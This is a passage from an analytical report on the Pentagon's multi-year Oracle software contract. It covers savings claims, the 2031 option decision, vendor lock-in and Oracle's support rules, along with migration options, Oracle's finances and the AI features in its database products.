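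The two accounts overlap in time but do not necessarily conflict. GAO accepted plans, an initial inventory and examples of monthly scorecards as proof that the department had set up a system. The inspector general visited individual commands and found that their records were incomplete. Evidence from the commands is more useful for checking savings on Oracle, because the licences are on their servers.

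The central records may still be weak. Davies's office had to ask each organisation what it spent on Microsoft software, and may well have had to do the same for Oracle. If so, the accuracy of the $441 million figure could depend on the organisations' replies.

Other departments have also struggled to track their software licences. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) recommends tracking the licences in use and regularly comparing them with purchase records. None of the nine agencies it examined, which did not include the Pentagon, had done this fully for its five most widely used licences. By early 2026 GAO had not closed any of its 18 recommendations. In July 2026 GAO found that the Department of Veterans Affairs still had not fully adopted sound management practices for its licence inventory project. The department had planned to spend about $985 million on software in fiscal year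 2025.

The Department of Justice has shown that an agency can at least track the Oracle licences it uses. In March 2025 it gave GAO evidence that it was following its new procedures for doing so, but it had not yet compared all its widely used licences with its purchases.

The Pentagon would have to do this on a much larger scale. Automated tools should help, since Oracle's database is a well-known commercial product. In an Air Force trial that ended in March 2017, a discovery tool identified commercial software at seven bases but missed programs the government had written itself. Besides finding each copy of the database, officials need to know which add-ons it uses and how many processor cores Oracle will count.

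The Air Force could provide the first good test. If it moves to the joint contract when its own agreement ends in February 2027, officials can compare the old and new prices for the same products. They should adjust for any change in terms, especially the loss of unlimited use, because a lower bill could just mean the Air Force is getting less.

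## How to decide on the second five years

The contract's first ordering period should end in July 2031. Before then the department must decide whether to use its option for another five years, which would let offices order up to $3.679 billion more. It could:

- take the option as written
- agree on a shorter extension with Oracle
- negotiate a new contract
- let the contract end and renew support through resellers or other federal agreements

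The Department of War could seek a shorter extension, since its rules let the two sides extend an ordering period by modifying the contract, normally up to ten years in total. Unlike using the option, this would need Oracle's consent and probably a new legal ground for skipping competition.

If the contract ended, the department's software would keep running because its perpetual licences would remain valid, and support ordered in June 2031 could continue for months. But hundreds of offices would then need another way to renew, and without a plan most would have to accept whatever price they were offered. Letting the option lapse therefore needs at least as much preparation as using it.

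### What the contracting officer must establish

The test for using an option became easier to pass a few months before the Oracle award. The older federal rule, *17.207 Exercise of options*, required the option to be the most advantageous way to meet the government's need. The contracting officer could check this by asking for new offers or examining market prices, or could rely on the short time since the contract was awarded as evidence.

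The Pentagon has used a revised rule since 1 February 2026. Schwabe's *Part 17—Special Contracting Methods* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the rule, shows the changes. The officer must now find that the price is "fair and reasonable based on current market conditions" and that using the option is in the government's best interest. A price can be fair without being the best available, and the revised rule no longer lists ways to test the market. The officer can still apply the older test, which would be sensible for a contract this large.

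The officer also has to confirm that money is available, that the department still needs the software, and that Oracle has performed acceptably. Under the Pentagon's supplement, the officer must also check that Oracle's cybersecurity assessments and certificates are no more than three years old. NIWC Pacific announced the five-year option in its December 2025 notice, which should satisfy the requirement to publicise it.

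Two other conditions could cause more trouble. First, the contract must state the option's price or explain how to calculate it. Fixed dollar prices until 2036 would meet this condition and protect the department from increases. A fixed discount from Oracle's price list would protect it less, because Oracle could raise the main database's list price, which it has long kept unchanged.

Second, under the rule, the agency should have evaluated the option during the original competition, but there was none. The Navy secretary's public-interest decision therefore needs to cover the second five years too. It probably does, since the Department of War included the option in the award notice that reported the decision. If it does not, the Navy will need a new decision and another 30-day notice to Congress. Officials should check this well before 2031.

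### How the Pentagon could become more dependent

Filipsson (2026), the former Oracle employee who wrote Redress Compliance's article on the 6% savings, gives the strongest warning about the contract. Filipsson argues that a customer can bargain with Oracle only while it could plausibly switch to another vendor, and that a joint contract makes the threat of leaving less credible. Managers are unlikely to pay for a migration when a convenient Oracle contract is already in place. One large negotiation every five years also replaces many smaller renewals, and Oracle's sales team can prepare for it years ahead.

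The department also loses knowledge as engineers who understand other databases retire or change jobs. By the eighth year of a contract, few people may know what else is available. Meanwhile, Oracle learns more about where the department uses its software. Oracle's support income also becomes safer, because fewer customers move to other databases or buy support from another company, which Filipsson says costs about half as much as Oracle's. On this account, the department gets its savings early and pays for them later, when it cannot leave and Oracle sets the terms.

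Government auditors, who don't sell advice, have found similar problems. In GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), one Pentagon project team reported that no contract term prevented it from leaving its cloud supplier, but the size and design of its system made switching too expensive. Another project bought its first licences cheaply, then found that the supplier charged more for additional ones.

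A calculation shows how this kind of dependence works. Support for the 64-core Intel server in the earlier examples costs $101,457 a year. Suppose that moving its database to another product would cost $600,000 and supporting the new product would cost $20,000 a year (both figures are invented).

| | Stay with Oracle | Move to another product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over five years | $507,285 | $700,000 |
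| Cost over ten years | $1,014,570 | $800,000 |

An official who compares costs over only the next five years will stay with Oracle, which could raise its fee by up to 38% before moving became cheaper. Over ten years, moving would save the office about $215,000. If the department compares costs over five years at each renewal, it could keep choosing Oracle long after leaving would have paid off. The 2031 review should compare costs over at least ten years.

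### What the Pentagon has not given up

The option for the second five years comes up in 2031, and the government can choose whether to use it. Filipsson is therefore wrong to describe 2036 as the first real chance to renegotiate and the purchasing question as closed until then. Even Oracle (2026) gave the $6.99 billion total only on the condition that the government uses the option. Filipsson also expects the cost of lost bargaining power to arrive when the option comes up.

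Beyond any guaranteed minimum, offices can order less from Oracle each year, and the award notice doesn't stop them from choosing another database. The article also claims that the department cannot move systems off Oracle or buy support elsewhere while the agreement lasts. That could be true if the full contract contains restrictions that the one-paragraph notice leaves out, but it would be odd for the government to accept a ban on leaving Oracle.

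The old system did not give offices much bargaining power either. In the Air Force's February 2026 renewal, resellers could compete only on their margin, and an order that small was unlikely to change Oracle's prices. Filipsson agrees that scattered buying favours Oracle and thinks the Pentagon was right to combine its purchases, but objects to the length of the deal.

The option could even help a customer that depends on Oracle. If it fixes prices, Oracle cannot use the 2031 renewal to raise them, and the department can still ask for better terms. The option is worth less if it guarantees only a discount from list prices that Oracle sets.

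But the right to stop buying is of little use to an office that cannot run its systems without Oracle. Those systems will need security fixes in August 2031 whatever the department decides. The department will have to spend money to make leaving Oracle practical.

### Oracle's rules on dropping support

An office that wants to spend less on support has to deal with Oracle's standard rules. The latest version of *Software Technical Support Policies* (Oracle, 2026), which took effect on 7 August 2026, requires customers to pay for a year of support in advance and does not normally allow refunds. The Pentagon may have negotiated different terms, so the examples below apply only if its contract follows the standard ones.

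Oracle groups a customer's licences into "license sets". Licences for the main database, its add-ons and its cheaper editions all belong to one set. The customer must buy the same level of support for the whole set. If it wants to stop paying for support on some of the licences, it has to give those licences up.

This rule could become stricter when the Pentagon buys as one customer. If Oracle treated the whole department as the customer, an Army office could not drop support and keep its licences while the Air Force still paid for support on its own licences. The contract should therefore define the customer under this rule as the office or service that placed the order.

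The rule may also be negotiable. Redress Compliance's *Oracle's Technical Support Policies* argues that many customers' contracts do not require them to follow it, and advises them to check the wording before accepting Oracle's position.

A second rule can eliminate the savings from cancelling. When a customer gives up some of the licences in an order, Oracle recalculates support for the rest at its current list price, less a "standard discount". Apart from normal annual increases, the new support bill cannot be higher than the old bill for all the licences, or lower than what the customer was already paying for the ones it keeps.

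An office with 100 Enterprise Edition processor licences from one order at the Navy's lower discount would pay $317,053 a year for support, including $126,821 for 40 of them. Giving up those 40 would save money only if the standard discount were more than about 49%. At list price, support for the other 60 would cost $627,000, so the limit would apply and the office would still pay $317,053. At that price, it would have to give up 70 of its 100 licences before its bill fell.

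Oracle applies this recalculation to each order separately. Three offices that order together may get a better discount, but if one later retires its system, the other two could face higher prices per licence. Before they place a joint order, they should get Oracle to agree in writing that each office can cancel its share without affecting the others.

A customer that returns to Oracle's support after a gap pays 150% of its last annual fee for each year it missed, plus the fee for the coming year. For the 64-core server, returning after two years would cost $405,828. The office would have paid $304,371 for the same three years if it had never stopped.

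Offices moving from a reseller to the joint contract need to be careful about gaps in support. Oracle may add a further charge when a customer that bought from a reseller lets its support lapse and then returns directly to Oracle. A Navy office could face this charge if its DLT support ran out before its new order began.

Oracle can change these policies at its discretion, although it promises not to reduce services materially during a period the customer has already paid for. Some public buyers accept this, including the Georgia Technology Authority, which buys technology for the state government and agreed in a 2021 contract amendment that Oracle could update its support policies. The Pentagon has more bargaining power and should insist that the policies in force when it signs an order continue to apply to that order.

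### Moving to another database

PostgreSQL is a free, open-source database that can replace Oracle's in many systems, but switching to it costs money. Engineers have to convert the database's structure, rewrite any programs written in Oracle's own language, copy the data and test the results. They may run both systems at once for months, and a military system also needs new security approval.

In the best-known large migration, Amazon reported in 2019 that its consumer business had moved 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases and cut its database costs by more than 60%. That shows a very large customer can leave, but the Pentagon should not expect the same result. Amazon moved to database services that it sells itself, with engineers who knew them well, and the saving does not include the cost of the migration work.

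This route works best for systems that the military built itself. The Marine Corps' logistics system runs on Oracle's E-Business Suite, which works only with Oracle's database. To leave that database, the Marine Corps would have to replace the whole application, which would cost far more and disrupt many more people than changing the database alone.

AI coding tools should make the conversion cheaper, because they can translate programs from Oracle's language and write tests that compare the old and new systems. They are less help in shortening security reviews or working out what an undocumented system is supposed to do. The tools are improving quickly, so a migration estimate from 2026 will be a poor guide to the cost in 2031. If the department decided a few years earlier that a move would cost too much, it should ask for a new estimate before using the option.

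An upgrade is a good time for an office to consider moving to another product, because it has to retest its systems either way and so would bear part of the cost of moving anyway. Oracle normally gives a major release five years of full support and may offer three more for an extra fee, so offices will have to upgrade many of their present databases by the early 2030s.

### Moving to a cloud database

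An office can also rent a database in the cloud, which saves it from buying and maintaining servers. But if it moves an Oracle database to Oracle's cloud, it still depends on Oracle just as much for the software and now depends on it for the computers too.

Two Oracle orders show how much competition can depend on the method of buying. *Oracle Secures $88.1M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Program Services* (EnvZone, 2026) reports that the Air Force's $88 million order for Oracle's cloud, which runs until December 2028, was a sole-source award with only $280,000 committed at signing. In August 2025, the Navy bought cloud services worth up to $6.8 million through the contract that replaced JEDI. Oracle also won that order, which drew four bids (HigherGov, 2025).

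So the Pentagon can get competing offers for cloud computing even when it cannot get them for Oracle's database. An office that moves to the cloud should use that competition and make sure it can switch providers later. In the 2025 agreement that GSA negotiated, Oracle agreed not to charge agencies for transferring existing systems out of its government clouds to another approved provider. The Pentagon should ask for the same term in any cloud order under the joint contract.

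### Using another company's support, or none

Some companies support Oracle software without Oracle's involvement. Their engineers answer questions, fix faults and suggest ways to block attacks, but they cannot supply Oracle's own updates. If they charge half of Oracle's price, an office saves a lot of money as long as it never returns to Oracle's support.

| Support for the 64-core server | Cost over five years | Penalty for returning to Oracle afterwards |
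|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $507,285 | None |
| Another company at half price | $253,643 | $760,928 |
| No support | $0 | $760,928 |

The penalty is three times what the office would have saved by using another company, so this option suits only a stable system that the office plans to retire.

Oracle's legal disputes have also narrowed the choice. Rimini Street, the best-known independent support company, agreed in a 2025 settlement to stop supporting PeopleSoft by the end of July 2028. The Army's personnel system runs on PeopleSoft, so the Army could not count on Rimini Street to support it in 2031.

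An office with perpetual licences may also keep running its software without support. It then loses the right to Oracle's security fixes and cannot copy them from a supported system. Navy offices need an exception to do this, because Navy policy requires them to keep support current.

An attack in 2025 shows why the Navy has that policy. In October 2025, Oracle issued an emergency fix for a flaw in E-Business Suite that let attackers take control of a server without logging in. Criminals had been using the flaw since August to steal data and demand money. Customers could install the fix only if they already had Oracle's updates from October 2023, so even those who had only fallen behind on updates faced extra work.

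Only customers paying Oracle for support had a right to the fix, and even they were exposed until Oracle released it. The Marine Corps and the defence agencies use the same suite for supplies and accounting. Going without support would be a reckless way to save money on systems like these, though it might be reasonable for an isolated archive in its last year of use.

### Restrictive licences at the Pentagon

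Licence terms can also make it harder to leave. For its 2023 report, GAO interviewed the cloud offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force and the managers of six cloud projects. All three offices and two of the projects had encountered licence terms or practices that limited their use of software in the cloud.

One supplier made a customer buy the same licences again before moving the software to the cloud. Two charged extra for using their products with another company's cloud, and one allowed its software only in its own cloud or those of selected partners. One military service's price would have risen from $0.19 to more than $385 per unit if it had bought certain licences through a different Pentagon agreement. GAO did not name the suppliers, so these cases are not evidence about Oracle in particular.

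Most of the projects that reported no problems had built their software for the cloud from the start. Many Oracle users have older systems that run on the military's own servers, and they could meet restrictions when moving them to the cloud, as the other projects did.

Officials could not put a figure on any of the five cost increases that GAO listed. Neither of the two affected projects had analysed the problem or planned how to reduce it. Without cost figures, a department cannot tell whether a less restrictive licence is worth the extra money.

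GAO recommended that the Pentagon give its offices guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the effects of these restrictions. The department agreed, and in January 2025 its chief information officer promised to issue guidance with a clear definition of restrictive licences by the end of June 2026. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in spring 2026. In July 2026, Kirsten Davies approved an instruction on buying technology. This is probably the promised guidance, since it has the same subject and arrived about three weeks after the deadline. Offices will still have to work out what the restrictions cost them.

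Congress has also taken up a bill, the SAMOSA Act, that would make agencies assess their software licences and how they use them. The House passed it unanimously on 15 December 2025, according to Rep. Shontel Brown's *Rep. Brown Legislation to Save Taxpayer Dollars Passes House* (2025). FedScoop noted that the House had passed an earlier version a year before, and that it too was left waiting for the Senate. The Pentagon can examine its Oracle licences without a new law and should not wait for one.

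### What to do before July 2031

Trial migrations are cheap compared with the contract. If offices spent up to the option period's limit, a 1% price cut would save about $37 million, so a $5 million trial would pay for itself if it helped the department get 0.14% off. Even if the trial failed, officials would learn which systems they could realistically move and should stop threatening to move the others.

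Limits on support increases are just as important. If Oracle raised a support fee by 4% a year, the bill in the tenth year would be 42% higher than in the first. A 2% limit would reduce that rise to 20%. Offices can ask for a limit before 2031, because Oracle says buyers can define some requirements in each order.

A careful buyer would work to roughly this timetable:

- **By February 2027:** Record the Air Force's licences, actual use and prices before its own agreement ends. Make sure that no office has a gap in support when it changes contracts.
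- **By the end of 2027:** Agree with Oracle on who counts as the customer under its support rules. Choose a system for a trial migration and request the money for it.
- **By May 2028:** Do the same count for the Navy before its agreement ends, and compare its prices with those under the joint contract.
- **During 2028 and 2029:** Move one medium-sized system that the military built itself to PostgreSQL. Record the cost, the staff hours, the faults, and how much work AI tools saved.
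- **By early 2030:** Get price comparisons from other large public customers and from advisers who do not earn more if the department stays with Oracle. Decide which systems to keep, move or retire.
- **By mid-2030:** Start negotiating with Oracle on limits to support increases, the right to cancel licences without losing discounts, and a possible shorter extension.
- **By January 2031:** Choose between the option and the alternatives, using ten-year costs. This leaves about six months to notify Oracle and, if the Navy needs a new public-interest decision, Congress.

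## What the contract is worth to Oracle and what it has to do with AI

The contract is small for a company of Oracle's size. Oracle (2026) reported revenue of $67.357 billion for the year to 31 May 2026. If offices order up to the ceiling in the first five years, Oracle will receive an average of $662 million a year, or about 1% of that revenue. The share is likely to shrink, because Oracle (2026) expects revenue of at least $90 billion in the current financial year.

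The contract matters more to Oracle's older software business, which had revenue of $24.5 billion, down 1% from the year before. Annual orders at the contract's ceiling would equal about 2.7% of that, although Oracle reports some of what the contract covers, such as consulting, separately.

### How much of it is new business

Many of the orders will renew support that the Pentagon already buys. The department has not published its current spending on Oracle, so the table can only illustrate how much of the spending would be new. It assumes that offices order $662 million a year.

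| Share of orders that is new business | New revenue per year | Compared with Oracle's 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $66 million | 0.1% |
| 25% | $166 million | 0.25% |
| 50% | $331 million | 0.5% |

Oracle could also earn more from its existing sales because it no longer shares the price with a reseller. In the earlier example, selling directly raised Oracle's income on a licence from $95 to $97. The same increase on every order would add about $14 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the work that resellers used to do.

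If the Pentagon's claimed savings are real, Oracle and its resellers will instead receive a combined $44 million or so less each year than they would have without the deal. That is less than 0.1% of Oracle's revenue, a small loss in exchange for a contract that makes its products easier to order for up to ten years.

### When an order becomes revenue

The $7 billion is a ceiling, so Oracle gets no revenue until offices place orders, and it may not record all the revenue from an order at once. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, it generally records revenue from a licence when the customer can download the software. It spreads support revenue over the period the support covers, though it usually bills for a year of support upfront.

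If an office orders the licences for the 64-core server in the earlier examples on 1 January, with a year of support, it pays $562,625. By the end of its financial year on 31 May, Oracle has recorded five months of support and the $461,168 for the licences, about $503,400 in total. It records the remaining seven months of support, about $59,200, the following year.

Investors also watch Oracle's backlog, which is contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet recorded. The company calls this "remaining performance obligations". It grew from $638 billion at the end of May to $664 billion at the end of August.

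The backlog probably excludes the unused part of the Pentagon's ceiling. Deloitte's *Considerations Related to Identifying Contracts With Customers Under Step 1* explains that an IDIQ contract needs an enforceable quantity before a company can treat it as a contract for accounting purposes. Estimates from the proposal stage do not count. The customer becomes committed when it places an order that specifies a quantity.

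Other government suppliers take a similar approach. Leidos, a large defence contractor, generally leaves out future IDIQ orders and unexercised options, according to a 2024 filing on CapEdge. Leidos does include future orders on some contracts if it can estimate them and the orders only release funding, with no separate price. Oracle's contract does not seem to fit that exception, because buyers agree a price for each order. V2X, another contractor, counts only firm orders, according to a filing on edgar.tools.

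Oracle did not mention the Pentagon contract in its September results. Any guaranteed minimum could have entered the backlog at signing, and firm orders should enter it as offices place them. But even the full $6.99 billion would be about 1% of the August backlog, so how Oracle accounts for the contract makes little difference to investors.

A firm order still carries some risk. Oracle warns that the US government can end any of its contracts for convenience, and that spending cuts or a shutdown can delay awards and payments.

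### How the shares reacted

Oracle's shares fell 4.6% in regular trading on 23 July, then rose between 2.5% and 3% after hours on news of the award, according to The Next Web. That left them roughly 2% below the previous day's close.

The contract alone does not easily explain the after-hours rise. Even if every order were new business and as profitable as Oracle's other sales, 1% more revenue would justify a rise of only about 1%. The Next Web reports that small investors saw the award as a sign of faster federal spending on technology, which may explain some of the difference. Shares also often recover a little after a sharp fall, and a few trades can move after-hours prices.

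Oracle's spending plans were a larger concern for investors that summer. Under a headline about nervousness over those plans, interactive investor's *ii view* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen 10% after the company's full-year results in June.

### Borrowing to build AI data centres

Oracle is spending heavily on data centres that other companies rent to train and run AI models. It published its latest quarterly figures on 10 September (Oracle, 2026). Results for the next quarter, which ended on 30 November, were not yet out in early December.

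| | Year to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $67.4 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Revenue from software support | $19.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Capital spending, mainly on data centres | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Cash left after capital spending | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Interest expense | $4.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
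| Borrowings at the end of the period | $129.5 billion | $125.3 billion |

Advance payments from customers supplied $11.4 billion of Oracle's $23.1 billion in cash from operations in the latest quarter. Without them, Oracle would have spent $16.8 billion more than its operations brought in. The payments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but Oracle still owes those customers the computing power they have paid for.

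Oracle also raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in the year to May 2026, according to Oracle (2026), and it planned to raise about $40 billion more in the following year. By the end of August it had raised half of that by selling new shares. It does not expect to issue more debt in calendar year 2026.

The Pentagon contract can pay for very little of this. At the latest quarter's rate, Oracle spends $662 million on data centres and equipment about every two days. Even if serving the Pentagon cost Oracle nothing, a year of orders at the ceiling would cover only about six weeks of interest.

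Support income as a whole is far more useful. Last year it was $19.8 billion, more than four times Oracle's interest expense, before deducting the cost of providing support. Nearly all support customers renew, so lenders can expect the money to keep coming in. But it equalled only 36% of capital spending, and Oracle needs much of it for staff, research, taxes and dividends, so the company cannot build its data centres at the present pace from support income alone.

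Oracle's support revenue fell 1% from a year earlier in the latest quarter. Revenue from new licences fell 15%, while cloud revenue rose 62%. Selling fewer new licences also reduces future support revenue. A contract that keeps a large customer renewing helps slow this decline, but Oracle's growth depends on its cloud business.

Oracle therefore has a strong reason to move its support customers to the cloud. Oracle says that customers who moved over the past three financial years added $5.4 billion to its annualised cloud revenue. The Pentagon should expect Oracle's sales staff to suggest the same move when its offices renew.

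### What Oracle's debts mean for the Pentagon

A buyer that depends on one supplier for up to ten years also has to consider whether the supplier can fulfill the contract. Oracle does not look close to failing. Its operating profit last year was $20.6 billion, about four and a half times its interest expense. The main danger is that its AI customers might not pay. Oracle warns that some customers may have heavy debts and that a few large ones account for much of its business in certain cloud services.

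If that happened, Oracle would probably keep supporting its database, which brings in dependable money. But it would have more reason to raise support prices or cut support staff. It is already reducing its workforce, and it recorded $1.8 billion in restructuring and related costs last year. Oracle acknowledges in its annual report that it can lose skilled employees and institutional knowledge through such changes.

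The Pentagon can prepare for this at little cost. Starting in the first year of the contract, it should record how quickly Oracle fixes serious faults, so that officials can notice any slowdown before they decide on the second five years. Limits on support price increases would protect it against the other risk.

### Which products include AI

The award notice does not mention AI, and the only AI claim in Oracle's announcement is the sales executive's remark about "cloud and AI technology". But the contract covers products with AI functions, because Oracle has added such functions to much of what it sells.

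The main example is the database itself, which the company now calls Oracle AI Database. Recent releases include three functions that Oracle highlights:

- **AI Vector Search** finds records with similar meanings, even if they use different words.
- **Select AI** uses a language model to turn a question in ordinary English into a database query.
- **Private AI Agent Factory** helps customers build agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps.

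Vector search turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. A model trained on language gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers, and the database looks for the closest matches. A mechanic who searches maintenance records for "hydraulic leak" could find a report of "fluid seeping from the actuator", which an ordinary keyword search would miss.

Offices may be able to get some of these functions without buying AI separately, by upgrading a database they already have, because support gives customers the right to new releases. An office would need to check which functions require other paid products and whether the application that uses the database works with the new release.

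The contract also covers software as a service. Oracle builds AI into its cloud applications for accounting, personnel and supply, but those run on Oracle's machines. An Army office that still uses PeopleSoft on military servers would not get the cloud applications by renewing its support.

### Running AI on military servers

An office can use vector search without much special equipment. Ten million maintenance records, each stored as a list of 1,024 four-byte numbers, take up about 41 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary large server. A small model that turns text into numbers can often run on ordinary processors too.

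A language model that writes answers needs much more. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running it at a useful speed for many people generally requires specialised AI chips. Oracle lets customers choose which language model to use with its database, so an office could pick a smaller one, but it would get weaker results on harder tasks.

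Many commercial customers avoid buying these chips by sending their questions to an AI company's servers over the internet. An isolated military network does not allow this, so the office would have to install a model on its own network, get security approval for it, and find staff to maintain it. The award notice does not list hardware or language models, so the office may have to buy both elsewhere.

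It should also keep the language model on a separate server. Adding 64 Intel cores to the database server would cost another $562,625 in the first year at the Navy's lower discount, because those cores would need database licences too. A separate machine without the database should not need these licences, as long as it is outside any group of virtual machines that Oracle might count.

The software also has to enforce existing access limits, so an AI summary must not reveal the contents of a classified record to a supply clerk who cannot open it. A badly written query can also produce a believable but wrong number. If Select AI leaves out one condition, it might count engines under repair as ready for use. Staff should test such a system on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it.

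Oracle offers a compromise between on-premises software and its public cloud. It can install and manage cloud equipment in a customer's own building, and it sells portable systems for places with poor or no network connections. These could bring AI closer to classified data, but they also make the military more dependent on Oracle for hardware and staff. An office could order them through this deal only if the contract's catalogue included them.

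AI functions could also make it harder to leave Oracle's database. An office that builds its searches and agents inside the database will have to rebuild and retest them if it moves to PostgreSQL, even if it had a choice of language models. Offices should keep their instructions, test questions and original text in a form that other systems can use.

### Where the Pentagon buys Oracle's cloud and other AI

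The department has other contracts for cloud computing and AI, and their value should not be added to this one's. The 2022 joint cloud contract, which replaced JEDI, lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. The Air Force's $88 million order for Oracle's cloud in early 2026 was also separate from the July contract.

The Pentagon made further agreements in May 2026 for AI on its classified networks. According to The Next Web, suppliers in the Pentagon's classified AI deals include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. These agreements involve AI much more directly than Oracle's contract, which mainly renews database licences and support.

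Oracle's AI boom also comes mostly from other contracts. In the quarter that included the July award, Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI cloud contracts, over four times the ten-year ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

The July contract may still support some AI projects. The best evidence of how many will be orders for specific AI services, equipment or consulting work. An order for "Oracle AI Database" is weak evidence of an AI project, because an office that only wants to maintain its old supply records will buy the same product.
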